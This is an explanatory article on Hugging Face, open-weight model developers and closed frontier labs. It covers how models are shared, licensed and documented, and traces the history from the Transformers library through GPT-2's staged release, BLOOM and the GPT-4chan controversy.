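# Open-source AI platforms and developers: Hugging Face, its peers and the closed frontier labs

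## How platform companies, open developers and frontier labs differ

Hugging Face is an American company that runs the Hub, the largest website for sharing AI models. Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded the company in New York in 2016. The Hub stores models, datasets and demonstration apps, and anyone with an account may upload to it. Many of the models come from volunteers. Others come from open developers, organisations such as Alibaba's Qwen team in China and Mistral in France that train models and publish their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model.

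Some of the best-known AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are frontier labs, meaning that they train models at or near the highest current capability. They keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access through their own services, so outsiders can use these closed models but can't get copies of them.

On 1 December 2026, the Hub held more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (demonstration apps), according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025.

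### Weights, training and inference

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Software splits the text into tokens, turns each token into numbers, and passes the numbers through a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. The model's architecture sets the sequence of operations, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds. A "70B" model has about 70 billion weights.

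To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in a stretch of text, and compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token. The developer then uses a standard procedure to calculate which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. For a large model, the developer repeats this over trillions of tokens on thousands of chips. The finished file doesn't list the training texts, so someone who downloads it cannot look up what the model was trained on.

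Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights on a far smaller set of examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A hospital might use it to teach a model the hospital's reporting style, and someone else might use it to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Some people fine-tune by adding an adapter, a small set of extra numbers used alongside the original weights, which stay unchanged.

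Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its weights in fewer bits. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card holds. A simple form of quantisation divides the weights into small groups and stores one step size *s* for each group, equal to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7. Each weight *w* then becomes the whole number *q* = round(*w*/*s*), which lies between −7 and 7 and fits in 4 bits. When the model runs, the software approximates the original weight as *s* × *q*. If a group contains 0.42, −0.17 and 0.05, the step is 0.06, the stored numbers are 7, −3 and 1, and the recovered weights are 0.42, −0.18 and 0.06. The file shrinks to little more than a quarter of its size, and the answers usually get slightly worse. The schemes in common use are more elaborate but use the same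 kind of rounding.

Fine-tuned and quantised versions are both derivative models, meaning models made by altering an existing one. Running any model to get answers is called inference. The computer loads the weights into memory, then calculates one token at a time, adding each to the text before calculating the next. This requires hardware with enough memory for the weights, so a person who lacks the weights or the hardware has to send the question to somebody who has both.

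### An open-weight model from upload to use

Meta published the language model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in July 2024. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but on its way to users it passed nearly every point where someone can exercise control.

Meta put the files in a repository, a project folder on the Hub, under its organisation account. According to Hugging Face's *Uploading models*, model repositories are ordinary Git repositories. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, keeps a record of every version. The uploader decides what to include. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends a separate repository for each variant of a model and advises uploaders to store weights in a format called safetensors instead of the older pickle. Safetensors is safer because it holds only numbers and their labels, whereas a pickle file can contain code that runs when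 somebody opens it.

The model card is the front page of a model's repository. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should describe the model's intended uses and limitations, training, datasets and test results. Machine-readable fields at the top list the task, the languages, the licence and, for a derivative, the base model. The site's search filters use these fields. Uploaders decide whether to provide any of this information, since Hugging Face's own course says that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

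The licence field is often empty too. Gabriel Toscano, a public policy student at Duke University, collected data on about 20,000 models from the Hub and found that about half had no licence. Toscano points out in *State of the Source at ATO 2025* that people who find such a model cannot easily tell what they may do with it. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 3.1. It lets most people use and modify the model free of charge but requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

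Meta also gated the repository, using an optional setting that requires users to give the authors their username and email address before they can reach the files. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that authors can ask further questions, and that they grant access to individual people, never to a whole organisation. Authors can also refuse access. In *Cannot download models*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, a user who had tried to download this model posted an error message showing that the repository's authors had rejected the request. Another user replied that the author has to give permission for each account, and mentioned that there are ways to download such models without it.

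A user whom Meta approves can download the model with one line of code, usually through Transformers, Hugging Face's free software library, which fetches and loads models by name. Hugging Face's documentation explains that the user can also request an exact version by its Git identifier, so that later changes to the repository don't affect a working program. Some models come with their own code, which the library will run if the user allows it. That code could harm the user's computer, so the user has to trust whoever uploaded it. The download figures on model pages are based on programs fetching models in this way. For models uploaded with one of the company's helper tools, Hugging Face counts one download each time a program loads the configuration file. An automated test that runs every night would add 365 downloads a year, so the figure doesn't measure how many people use a model.

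At 140 gigabytes, the original is too big for most private users, so volunteers download the weights, quantise them and upload the results to new repositories under their own names. The checklist asks them to name the original in the card's base-model field, and the Hub then links the copies to their source in a family tree. According to Hugging Face's spring survey, individuals and small groups who do this work "now steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". The most prolific is Unsloth, which Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, calls a community account and ranks as the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub. Meta's licence still binds people who use a volunteer's copy, but its gate does not carry over to the new repository, and the volunteer decides whether to add one.

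People without suitable hardware can use Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*, which connects developers to outside companies that run open models on their own machines. Users can send requests through Hugging Face, which bills them at the provider's rates and says it adds no fee, or straight to the provider, using an account they hold there. Either way, the provider receives the text of the question, can decline to answer it, and chooses which models are worth the cost of running. jambonz's *Hugging Face* guide, written for people who build telephone voice agents, lists a smaller Llama 3.1 model among the common picks. It also explains the error "410 Gone", which appears when a provider has stopped supporting a model.

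That error is only an inconvenience, because the user can pick another provider or rent a machine and load the same weights. If Meta deleted its repository and Hugging Face deleted every copy on the Hub, the model would still run wherever somebody had saved it. For the same reason, Meta cannot repair a fault in copies that people already have, or see how they use them.

### A request to a closed model

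A question to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's closed models, takes a shorter path. The user types it into an app, or a program sends it with a key that identifies the account, and it goes to servers that Anthropic owns or rents. Software there can screen the text for forbidden subjects and add instructions the user never sees. The model then runs, and more software may check the answer before it goes back. Anthropic charges by the token, and the list price for Fable 5 was $50 per million output tokens, according to 凤凰网科技.

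The user of a closed model sees only the answer. The model's owner can see both the question and the answer, unless a contract limits what it keeps. Such contracts are common enough that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists zero data retention among the default features that give closed services an edge with businesses.

The owner can also change the model at any time. It may retrain the weights, rewrite the hidden instructions or tighten a filter, and the user may notice only that the answers have changed. One product name can cover more than one model. A ranking that Mozilla reproduces lists Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol "as deployed systems with fallbacks", meaning that a second model takes over when the first does not answer. To change the answers, users can only reword their requests or use whatever settings or paid fine-tuning the owner offers, and even a fine-tuned version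 stays on the owner's servers.

The owner of a closed model can refuse a single question, close an account or block a whole country. It can also retire the model, which takes it away from everyone at once because nobody else has a copy. This control also lets the owner fix a dangerous fault for all users in an afternoon, and spot and cut off customers who misuse the model. An open developer gives up both of these abilities when it publishes its model.

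A provider that hosts an open model reads the user's requests and may filter them or withdraw the service, just as Anthropic may. But the user can leave the provider and run the same model elsewhere.

### The kinds of actor

The table sorts the main organisations by the part they play.

| Kind of actor | Examples | What it does | What it controls | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform company | Hugging Face, Civitai, Alibaba's ModelScope, GitHub | Hosts models and code that others make | What stays online, how search ranks it, the default settings | Subscriptions and computing services |
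| Corporate open developer | Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral | Trains models and publishes the weights | Licence, gate, what it discloses | Cloud services, advertising or paid access |
| Non-profit open developer | EleutherAI, Allen Institute for AI | Trains models for research and publishes weights, code and data | Licence and documentation | Grants and donations |
| Frontier lab | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Trains the most capable models and keeps most of them closed | Weights, filters, accounts, prices | Subscriptions and charges per token |
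| Chipmaker | Nvidia, AMD | Sells processors and publishes models that run well on them | Hardware and the software closest to it | Chip sales |

Among the platforms, Civitai specialises in image-generation models, most of them small derivatives made by hobbyists. ModelScope is Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to the Hub. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, stores mainly code and limits file sizes, so developers usually store large weights elsewhere. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a count of more than 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from one million in 2020.

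A small group of open developers does most of the original work. Lambert and Brand (2026) base their survey of open language models on about 1,500 mainline models from makers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, and describe these models as the foundation of the whole ecosystem. The non-profits are far smaller and have a different purpose. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers, and its director, Stella Biderman, said in Capacity's *Show Your Training Data* that transparency is at the core of its mission. The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle, publishes the OLMo models with their training data.

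Chipmakers are the newest companies to publish models in large numbers. In the first seven months of 2026, Nvidia and AMD each put more than 200 new model repositories on the Hub, more than any other company, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. Hugging Face attributes this to the fact that many of these models also demonstrate the companies' chips. AMD's largest uploads were conversions of other developers' models. Nvidia also trains its own. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Nvidia announced it would publish future releases in four of its model families under OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation designed for AI models.

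Several organisations belong in more than one row. Alibaba trains Qwen, owns ModelScope, sells cloud computing and invests in chip design. Google runs a frontier lab, publishes the open-weight Gemma models and makes its own AI processors. OpenAI, also a frontier lab, has published open weights for gpt-oss-120b. Hugging Face uses that model to show how a third party, the French cloud company Scaleway, can serve a model, which lets people use it without going through OpenAI. Hugging Face also trains a family of small models, SmolLM. Nvidia, already a chipmaker and an open developer, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face.

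Such overlaps matter for platform neutrality, which means treating all model makers, chips and cloud services alike in hosting, search, ranking and default settings. A company that only hosts models has little reason to favour one over another, but training models or selling chips gives it a reason. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a small change to a ranking or default setting.

### Open weights and open-source AI

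Companies often call their models "open source" when they have published only the weights. In software the term has had a settled meaning since the late 1990s, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the American non-profit that maintains that definition, issued a separate one for AI in October 2024. It starts from four freedoms. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To exercise them, people need what the OSI calls the preferred form for making modifications, and this has three parts:

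- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list which data are public and which a third party can supply, and say where to get them.
- **Code:** the complete source code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, under a licence that the OSI has approved.
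- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under terms that the OSI has approved.

The OSI applies the same test to the parts of a system, so a developer may not call the weights alone "open source" unless they come with the data information and the training code.

The OSI's rule on training data is a compromise. A hospital cannot lawfully publish its patients' records, so requiring every dataset would disqualify most medical models. The OSI lets the developer describe such records instead. Its explanation, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, describes the requirement as all the training data that the developer can legally share. However, outsiders cannot search the withheld records for errors, bias or private details, and a "substantially equivalent" model may still differ from the original in ways nobody can trace.

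A Linux Foundation report (2025) compares model weights released on their own to compiled software, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read. The comparison is apt because people who have only the weights cannot find out why the model behaves as it does, or remove a questionable source from the training data and retrain it. But it slightly understates how easily weights can be modified, since people fine-tune published weights every day, while compiled programs are hard to alter.

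In a January 2025 training session, the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network that promotes open-source software, gave EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo as examples of open-source AI. It named Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as models that do not qualify. The models that qualify tend to come from non-profits rather than companies.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, looked at the question again in August 2026 and found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked came with the data recipe that the OSI definition requires. Mozilla had endorsed that definition in 2024, so it was applying a standard it already favoured. Under the comparison, it prints ten criteria from the OSI's older definition for software, which do not mention training data, so scoring the models against that list would be the wrong test. Because Mozilla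 checked only notable releases, its finding leaves room for exceptions. Fully open models do exist, and in the report's introduction Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

The Open Source Initiative notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence it has approved, but that this does not make them open-source AI, since a licence covers only what the developer chose to publish. Other developers write their own terms. Toscano describes a Qwen licence that restricts products with more than 100 million active users, Llama 4 terms that exclude use in the European Union, and DeepSeek and Grok licences that link to acceptable-use policies on separate web pages. Developers can change those pages later, which leaves users unsure what they agreed to.

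Some groups doubt that a pass-or-fail test is the right way to judge openness. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares models on their openness, argues that a single definition is no longer enough. Mark Surman of Mozilla and a large group of co-authors from universities, companies and civil society propose treating openness as a gradient, with separate judgements for data, code, weights and documentation. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* says the framework deliberately names no correct level. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends a fixed line, arguing that a sliding scale can obscure how partial release shifts power. When data and code stay private, it argues, the original developer's decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Both approaches describe Llama 3.1 in much the same way. Its weights are available to anyone Meta approves, the code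 to run it is public, the licence has conditions, and the training data remain undisclosed. The gradient records that mixture, while the OSI's test classes the model as not open source.

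## 2016 to 2022: from chatbot maker to host of shared models

Delangue, Chaumond and Wolf started out making an app for teenagers. By the end of 2019 they had dropped it, and more than a thousand companies were using their free software library. The change began when Google published a language model in late 2018.

### The chatbot

According to Contrary Research (2026), which profiles start-ups for investors, Delangue had worked at several young companies and Chaumond had been an engineer at France's economy ministry. The two friends took an online engineering course from Stanford and organised a study group for it. Wolf, who had left academic research for patent law and had played in a band with Chaumond, joined the group. By the end of the course the three had agreed to start a company.

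They built a chatbot that acted as a digital friend, and named the company after the hugging-face emoji. In his launch post on Product Hunt (2017), Delangue described an AI meant to entertain people and engage their feelings, not to be useful or accurate. The company had raised $1.2 million from backers including the New York investor Betaworks and the basketball player Kevin Durant. VentureBeat reported that the bot analysed a user's tone and word choice to decide which news to chat about and which animated images to send. Chaumond later told Sifted that French investors would never have funded a virtual friend with no source of income, whereas American investors found it half-baked but fun.

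Teenagers used the chatbot, and its users had exchanged more than 20 million messages with it by December 2017, according to Delangue (2017), *Becoming friend with an artificial intelligence*. The total was more than 200 million by July 2018, according to the company's press release, PR Newswire's *Hugging Face's artificial intelligence wants to become your artificial BFF* (2018). Both figures come from the company, which was still promoting the chatbot only months before it changed course.

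### One interface for many models

Google published a model called BERT in late 2018. It had trained BERT by hiding words in sentences and adjusting the weights until the model could guess the hidden words from those on either side. Anyone could take the finished weights, fine-tune them on a modest number of labelled examples, and get a program that sorted film reviews or found answers in a document. Google's code ran on TensorFlow, its own toolkit for building neural networks, but many researchers used PyTorch, a rival toolkit from Facebook.

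Hugging Face's engineers published a PyTorch version within a week, according to Contrary Research. They rewrote BERT's operations in PyTorch and loaded Google's weights into it, so nobody had to repeat the training. Chaumond has said this made the company's direction clear. The engineers then converted other models and collected them in a free library, which they named Transformers after the architecture that BERT and its successors share. In November 2019, Hugging Face's guest post on the TensorFlow blog listed Bing, Apple and the British bank Monzo among the companies using the library in their products. A month later the company raised $15 million. It had 15 employees, and people had downloaded the library more than a million times, according to IBL News, in *Hugging Face Raises $15 million to Expand its Open Source Software*.

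The library gave models from different makers the same interface. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) divides every model into a tokenizer, a transformer and a head. The tokenizer turns text into numbers, the transformer does most of the calculation, and the head is a small final part that turns the result into an answer for one task, such as a label or the next word. The library keeps each model together with the tokenizer it was trained with, because any other would feed it the wrong numbers. A programmer asks for a model by name, and the library reads the model's settings and picks the right code. The programmer can try a competing model by changing the name and little else in the program.

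A shared interface mattered because it reduced the code needed to connect models to applications. Suppose there are 15 families of models and 100 applications that might use them. Without a shared interface, connecting every family to every application takes 15 × 100 = 1,500 pieces of code. With one, each family and each application needs only one piece of code to connect to the library, for a total of 15 + 100 = 115. The real saving is smaller because few people want every combination, but adding a sixteenth family now takes one new piece of code instead of 100.

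Model makers therefore had a reason to use the library's format, because it put their work in front of everyone who already used the library. Each new model gave users another reason to choose the library. The company added a website, then called the Model Hub, which gave each uploaded model its own page. Users had uploaded 2,097 models by the time Wolf and colleagues revised their paper in 2020. They describe how the Allen Institute for AI used the site to distribute SciBERT, a model for scientific text, during a COVID-19 research challenge. They also describe Plotly, a company that makes data dashboards, which wanted to summarise documents but did not need to train a model. Its staff found a suitable model on the site and used it without doing any research of their own.

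Google already ran a hub for TensorFlow models and Facebook ran one for PyTorch models, but models in Transformers could move between the two toolkits. Hugging Face also accepted only one broad type of model at first, so it knew the structure of each upload and could let visitors run the model on its page. Other language-processing libraries, including spaCy and AllenNLP, began to build on Transformers and the Hub, which brought in their users.

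This account comes largely from the company, and it doesn't separate the effect of the interface from the effects of free hosting and general enthusiasm for BERT. The growth itself is hard to dispute, since the Hub had 3 million models in December 2026, more than 1,400 times the 2020 figure. The company put this growth ahead of income and began charging for its services only in 2021.

The same design made it harder to leave Hugging Face, which gave the company influence over model makers. A program written for Transformers can switch from one company's model to another's in seconds, but by default the library looks up model names on the Hub. A user who wants to leave has to change where the program finds its models, and a rival site has to persuade model makers to upload there too.

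### OpenAI takes another course

In February 2019, while Hugging Face was making other people's models easier to download, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version of it. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had rated well. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code because people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. The released version had 117 million weights, about 8% of the full size.

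OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who did so first and to give others time to discuss the consequences. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to hold the model back but criticised how it had done so, arguing that hinting at dangers without evidence carries its own risks.

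In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing larger versions one at a time and studying their use in between. It released 345 million weights that month, gave selected research partners the larger versions, and followed with 774 million in August. The full model came out in November. By then OpenAI had some results to report:

- Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the next smaller one 6.07, so the last step up added little.
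- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four extremist positions, which showed that misuse was possible.
- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company judged too low to rely on alone.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The last finding is somewhat uncertain, since OpenAI also admitted it could not know of every threat. The delay also had less effect over time, because other groups had published larger models by the time OpenAI finished. OpenAI completed the schedule anyway, saying it wanted to offer a test case for future developers. Wolf and colleagues soon listed GPT-2 with BERT among the most popular models on Hugging Face's site.

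OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. In June 2020 it offered access only through an API, a service that lets a customer's program send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research; the models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights anyway; and the company could respond to misuse of the API but could not recall a published model. Customers had to pass a review before launching an application, and OpenAI would cut off those who used the service for spam or harassment. It also offered access to academics, starting with a very small number despite tens of thousands of applications.

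An API could permanently replace publication, which staged release had only delayed. Both commercial and safety motives favoured the API, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. In comments to the US government, OpenAI (2024) argued that the choice had proved worthwhile because the company and Microsoft could cut off state-backed hackers who were using later models. Less than a year later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). By then, most of the leading labs had followed OpenAI's example for their strongest models.

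### BigScience builds a model in public

Academic researchers could query GPT-3 but not examine it. In late 2020 and early 2021, Wolf discussed the problem with Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the agency that buys France's research supercomputers, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the centre that runs one of them. That machine, Jean Zay, had almost 2,700 graphics processors. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) recount in *BigScience* that the three soon decided to train a very large language model in the open. GENCI granted the computing time, and Hugging Face and French language researchers began a collaboration called BigScience.

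More than 1,200 people registered. The organisers later found that 365 of them had contributed directly to the published results, so most members watched, advised or stopped taking part. The organisers counted 38 places where contributors lived, with the largest group in the United States, although press reports said the project's researchers came from more than 60 countries. Only 24 members answered a closing survey, and most of them were unpaid volunteers who wanted to learn or believed in the project's aims.

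Members split the work among 30 groups, up from 10 at the start, covering subjects from data collection to law. Each group had chairs, who told the others about decisions that might affect them. The groups worked by consensus, dealing with the concerns of anyone a decision affected, and anyone with relevant expertise, before going ahead. They preferred written discussion because no meeting time suited every continent. By default, everyone could read the working documents. The members also wrote an ethical charter, whose values included inclusivity, openness and responsibility. Many had no time for the debates about its wording, so the organisers put the final version to them in a questionnaire.

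This was slow, and the project had to keep to the supercomputer's schedule. The group setting the rules for handling data had to work in parallel with the group collecting it, though ideally the rules would have come first. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it could not hire staff or pay for data licences. When seeking consensus threatened a deadline, Hugging Face often used its own resources to solve the problem, and two of its employees managed the project, one full-time and one part-time. Akiki and colleagues write that without such help it is "far from certain" the project would have achieved what it did. They also note that a much smaller team could have trained the model, but would not have met the project's aims of inclusion and responsibility.

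The result was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues describe in *BLOOM* (2022) how they trained it on 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Training ran for about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia processors. Each processor had 80 gigabytes of memory, far less than the weights alone needed, so the engineers split each copy of the model across many processors and ran several copies side by side on different text. One or two processors failed in a typical week, but little work was lost because the system saved its progress every three hours and switched to spare machines.

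BigScience published BLOOM in six sizes in July 2022, along with the training code and a log of the problems the team had met. The team estimated that the electricity for the final training run caused 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, against about 500 for GPT-3, mainly because BLOOM was trained in France, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants. BLOOM's figure rose to 81 tonnes when the team included emissions from making the equipment and from the energy it used while idle.

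According to Le Scao and colleagues, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China building large language models before BigScience. BLOOM showed that a loose international collaboration using a public supercomputer could produce a model of GPT-3's size and document how it did so. The project is weaker evidence that such a group can run itself, since a company supplied the managers and set many of the deadlines. It also needed a million hours of processor time from the French state, which few research groups could get.

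### Why few people used BLOOM

BLOOM's size was the most obvious obstacle. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 352 gigabytes, and BigScience's own demonstration service ran it on 16 processors. Willison (2023), a programmer who follows these models closely, wrote that models of this size were "far too big to run on a single machine at home" when describing Petals, a project that let volunteers each run part of BLOOM and pass the results over the internet. Few people could run BLOOM, although anyone could download its weights. OpenAI had given the same difficulty as its second reason for keeping GPT-3 on its own servers.

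Size doesn't explain everything, because BLOOM also came in smaller versions. Willison relayed a report that a fine-tuned version with 7 billion weights ran on an Apple laptop at 16 tokens a second. But BLOOM's results were mediocre. On most of the English comprehension tasks that Le Scao and colleagues tried, BLOOM and similar models scored, on average, about as well as guessing. BLOOM matched or beat Meta's similarly sized OPT when given one worked example, but generally trailed it when given none. Its translations were often good, but from English to French it scored 34 points on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, against almost 44 for a specialised translation model. Between Swahili and Yoruba, which had little text in the training data, it scored about 1.

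The likely cause was too little training for the model's size. During the project, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used, and suggested roughly 20 tokens for each weight, whereas BLOOM had about 2. The BigScience team responded by extending the training from 341 billion tokens to 366 billion, but had to repeat old text. Meta trained the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, released in February 2023, on a trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as BLOOM's version of the same size. LLaMA's text was also mostly in English, while BLOOM's was spread over dozens of languages.

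ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and people came to expect models to answer questions in conversation. Analytics India Magazine wrote that BLOOM had lost relevance partly because it couldn't do this, and that LLaMA had done more for open-source AI. BLOOM's licence allowed commercial use with some limits and the first LLaMA's did not, so licensing explains little of LLaMA's greater influence. Even The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter whose author had championed BLOOM before seeing its results, later called its performance underwhelming outside its multilingual abilities.

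The project's influence outlasted the model. Some members went on to join BigCode, a similar collaboration on models for programming. For *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) selected 38 popular, much-discussed models from the Hub, including BigCode's StarCoder but not BLOOM. Wolfe writes in *The History of Open-Source LLMs* that early open models in general performed poorly but that everything that came later built on them.

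### Model cards

These years also produced documentation habits that open developers and frontier labs still follow. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their most demanding request was for separate test results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. Developers had usually published only an average score, but a face-recognition system with a high average may still fail often on, say, older women with dark skin.

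OpenAI published a model card with the full GPT-2 later that year. Hugging Face went further and, from 2020, displayed each model's card, if it had one, on the model's page. For BLOOM, members of several working groups wrote the card together in live sessions, and Mitchell was among the project's major contributors. As the number of uploads grew, however, the site came to depend on people without such help to write cards voluntarily.

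For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on all 1.86 million public models then on the Hub and found that 67% had a model card. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. When a derivative model and its parent both had cards, the parent's was on average about twice as long. About 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which fine-tuning software inserts when it writes a card for the user.

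Liu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that only about 52% of models had complete cards, and which attributed the gaps to weak incentives, scattered tools and uncertainty about what to include. Both percentages count every model equally, including the many experiments that hardly anyone downloads, so they probably understate how well widely used models are documented.

Popular models have problems too. Liu and colleagues read 662 discussions about their 38 models and found 72 mentions of documentation or example code. Some users wanted basic guidance, and others reported that code copied exactly from the card did not work, including one who had found a misspelt command in it. Complaints and requests about access were slightly more common, at 85, and most concerned the gates on Meta's Llama models. The study counted only what people chose to write about, so it can't show how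 many read a card and found what they needed. Neither study checked whether the cards were accurate. Even a long card may omit the separate test results that Mitchell and colleagues thought most important.

### Responsible AI Licences

A model card can only warn against a use, so BigScience tried to forbid some uses with a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). This type of licence lets people use and alter a model free of charge provided they avoid certain uses. The BLOOM version has 13 restrictions, including bans on using the model to give medical advice, to harass people, or to spread text without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

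The lawyers and researchers who drafted BLOOM's licence counted both fine-tuning the model and training a new model on its outputs as using it. If they had left out training on outputs, developers could easily have avoided the restrictions. Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on the same restrictions. The licence applies only to the weights, and BigScience released the code under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence. A month after BLOOM's release, the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted a closely related licence, which introduced the idea to a far larger public.

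A model under such a licence is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definitions, which allow no limits on what people use it for. Such limits can also cause practical problems. A ban on medical advice applies to a clinic that has tested its tool thoroughly as well as to a careless website, and users have to guess how a court would read the vaguer terms. Le Scao and colleagues seem to have accepted that BLOOM is not open source, since they call it "open-access" and describe the licence as a balance between openness and responsible use.

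Such licences are also hard to enforce when people run their own copies in private, because the rights holder has to learn of a breach, identify who is responsible and go to court. BigScience had no legal entity, so it is unclear who would have brought a case over BLOOM. The licences are more likely to restrain companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, than the scammers people worry about most.

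Laufer and colleagues found signs that many people ignore such terms. They compared licences in about 320,000 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that 15% differed. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. The licences that derivatives dropped most often included the one used for Stable Diffusion, Google's for Gemma and several of Meta's for Llama. BLOOM's licence ranked in the middle. Some of the changes may be lawful, and the researchers did not check them individually. But a permissive label on a restricted model misleads the next user, who may never learn of the restrictions. The researchers conclude that the wish for openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

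### A scale of release

By 2023, developers had released models in so many ways that "open" and "closed" no longer described them well. Irene Solaiman, who worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI before joining Hugging Face, proposed a six-level scale of openness in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most a description of the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
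| Gradual or staged | Smaller or partial versions first | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Access for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | The weights, the code and the training data or detailed access to it | BLOOM |

Solaiman argued that the more open a model is, the more people can examine it and adapt it to their needs, but the less control its developer has over harmful uses. Keeping a model more closed preserves that control but concentrates power in the developer's hands. She did not recommend one level of openness for every model, and thought developers needed safeguards suited to whichever level they chose.

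The step from the fourth level to the fifth matters more than its place on the scale suggests, because a developer cannot recall published weights. Staged release is more a path than a level, and GPT-2 ended up downloadable. The scale measures what people can obtain and mostly leaves out what the licence lets them do with it. BLOOM could therefore stand at the fully open end and still fail the Open Source Initiative's test, because its licence forbade 13 uses.

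## Since 2022: how platforms decide what may be hosted

Hugging Face let people upload models before it had detailed rules about which ones were allowed. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, required uploads to be lawful and not misleading, and allowed the company to remove anything it had concerns about. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai moved from general terms like these to fuller policies, often after a public row, which at Hugging Face was about a model trained on hate speech.

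### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board known for racism and antisemitism. Bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, then posed as humans on the board and wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. In June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the experiment and put the model on the Hub. The model's card warned that the output would very likely be offensive and advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits.

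In *Decision to Post*, a thread on the model's page, a user called KCramer accepted the reasons for training the model but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. A doctor who works on safety research wanted access limited to people who described their research and signed an agreement, as is common with medical datasets. Kilcher challenged critics to name a harm that people could not already cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. His argument was about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing tools allow. The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, answered that Kilcher had saved others the work of training such a model and given them code for running it on a server.

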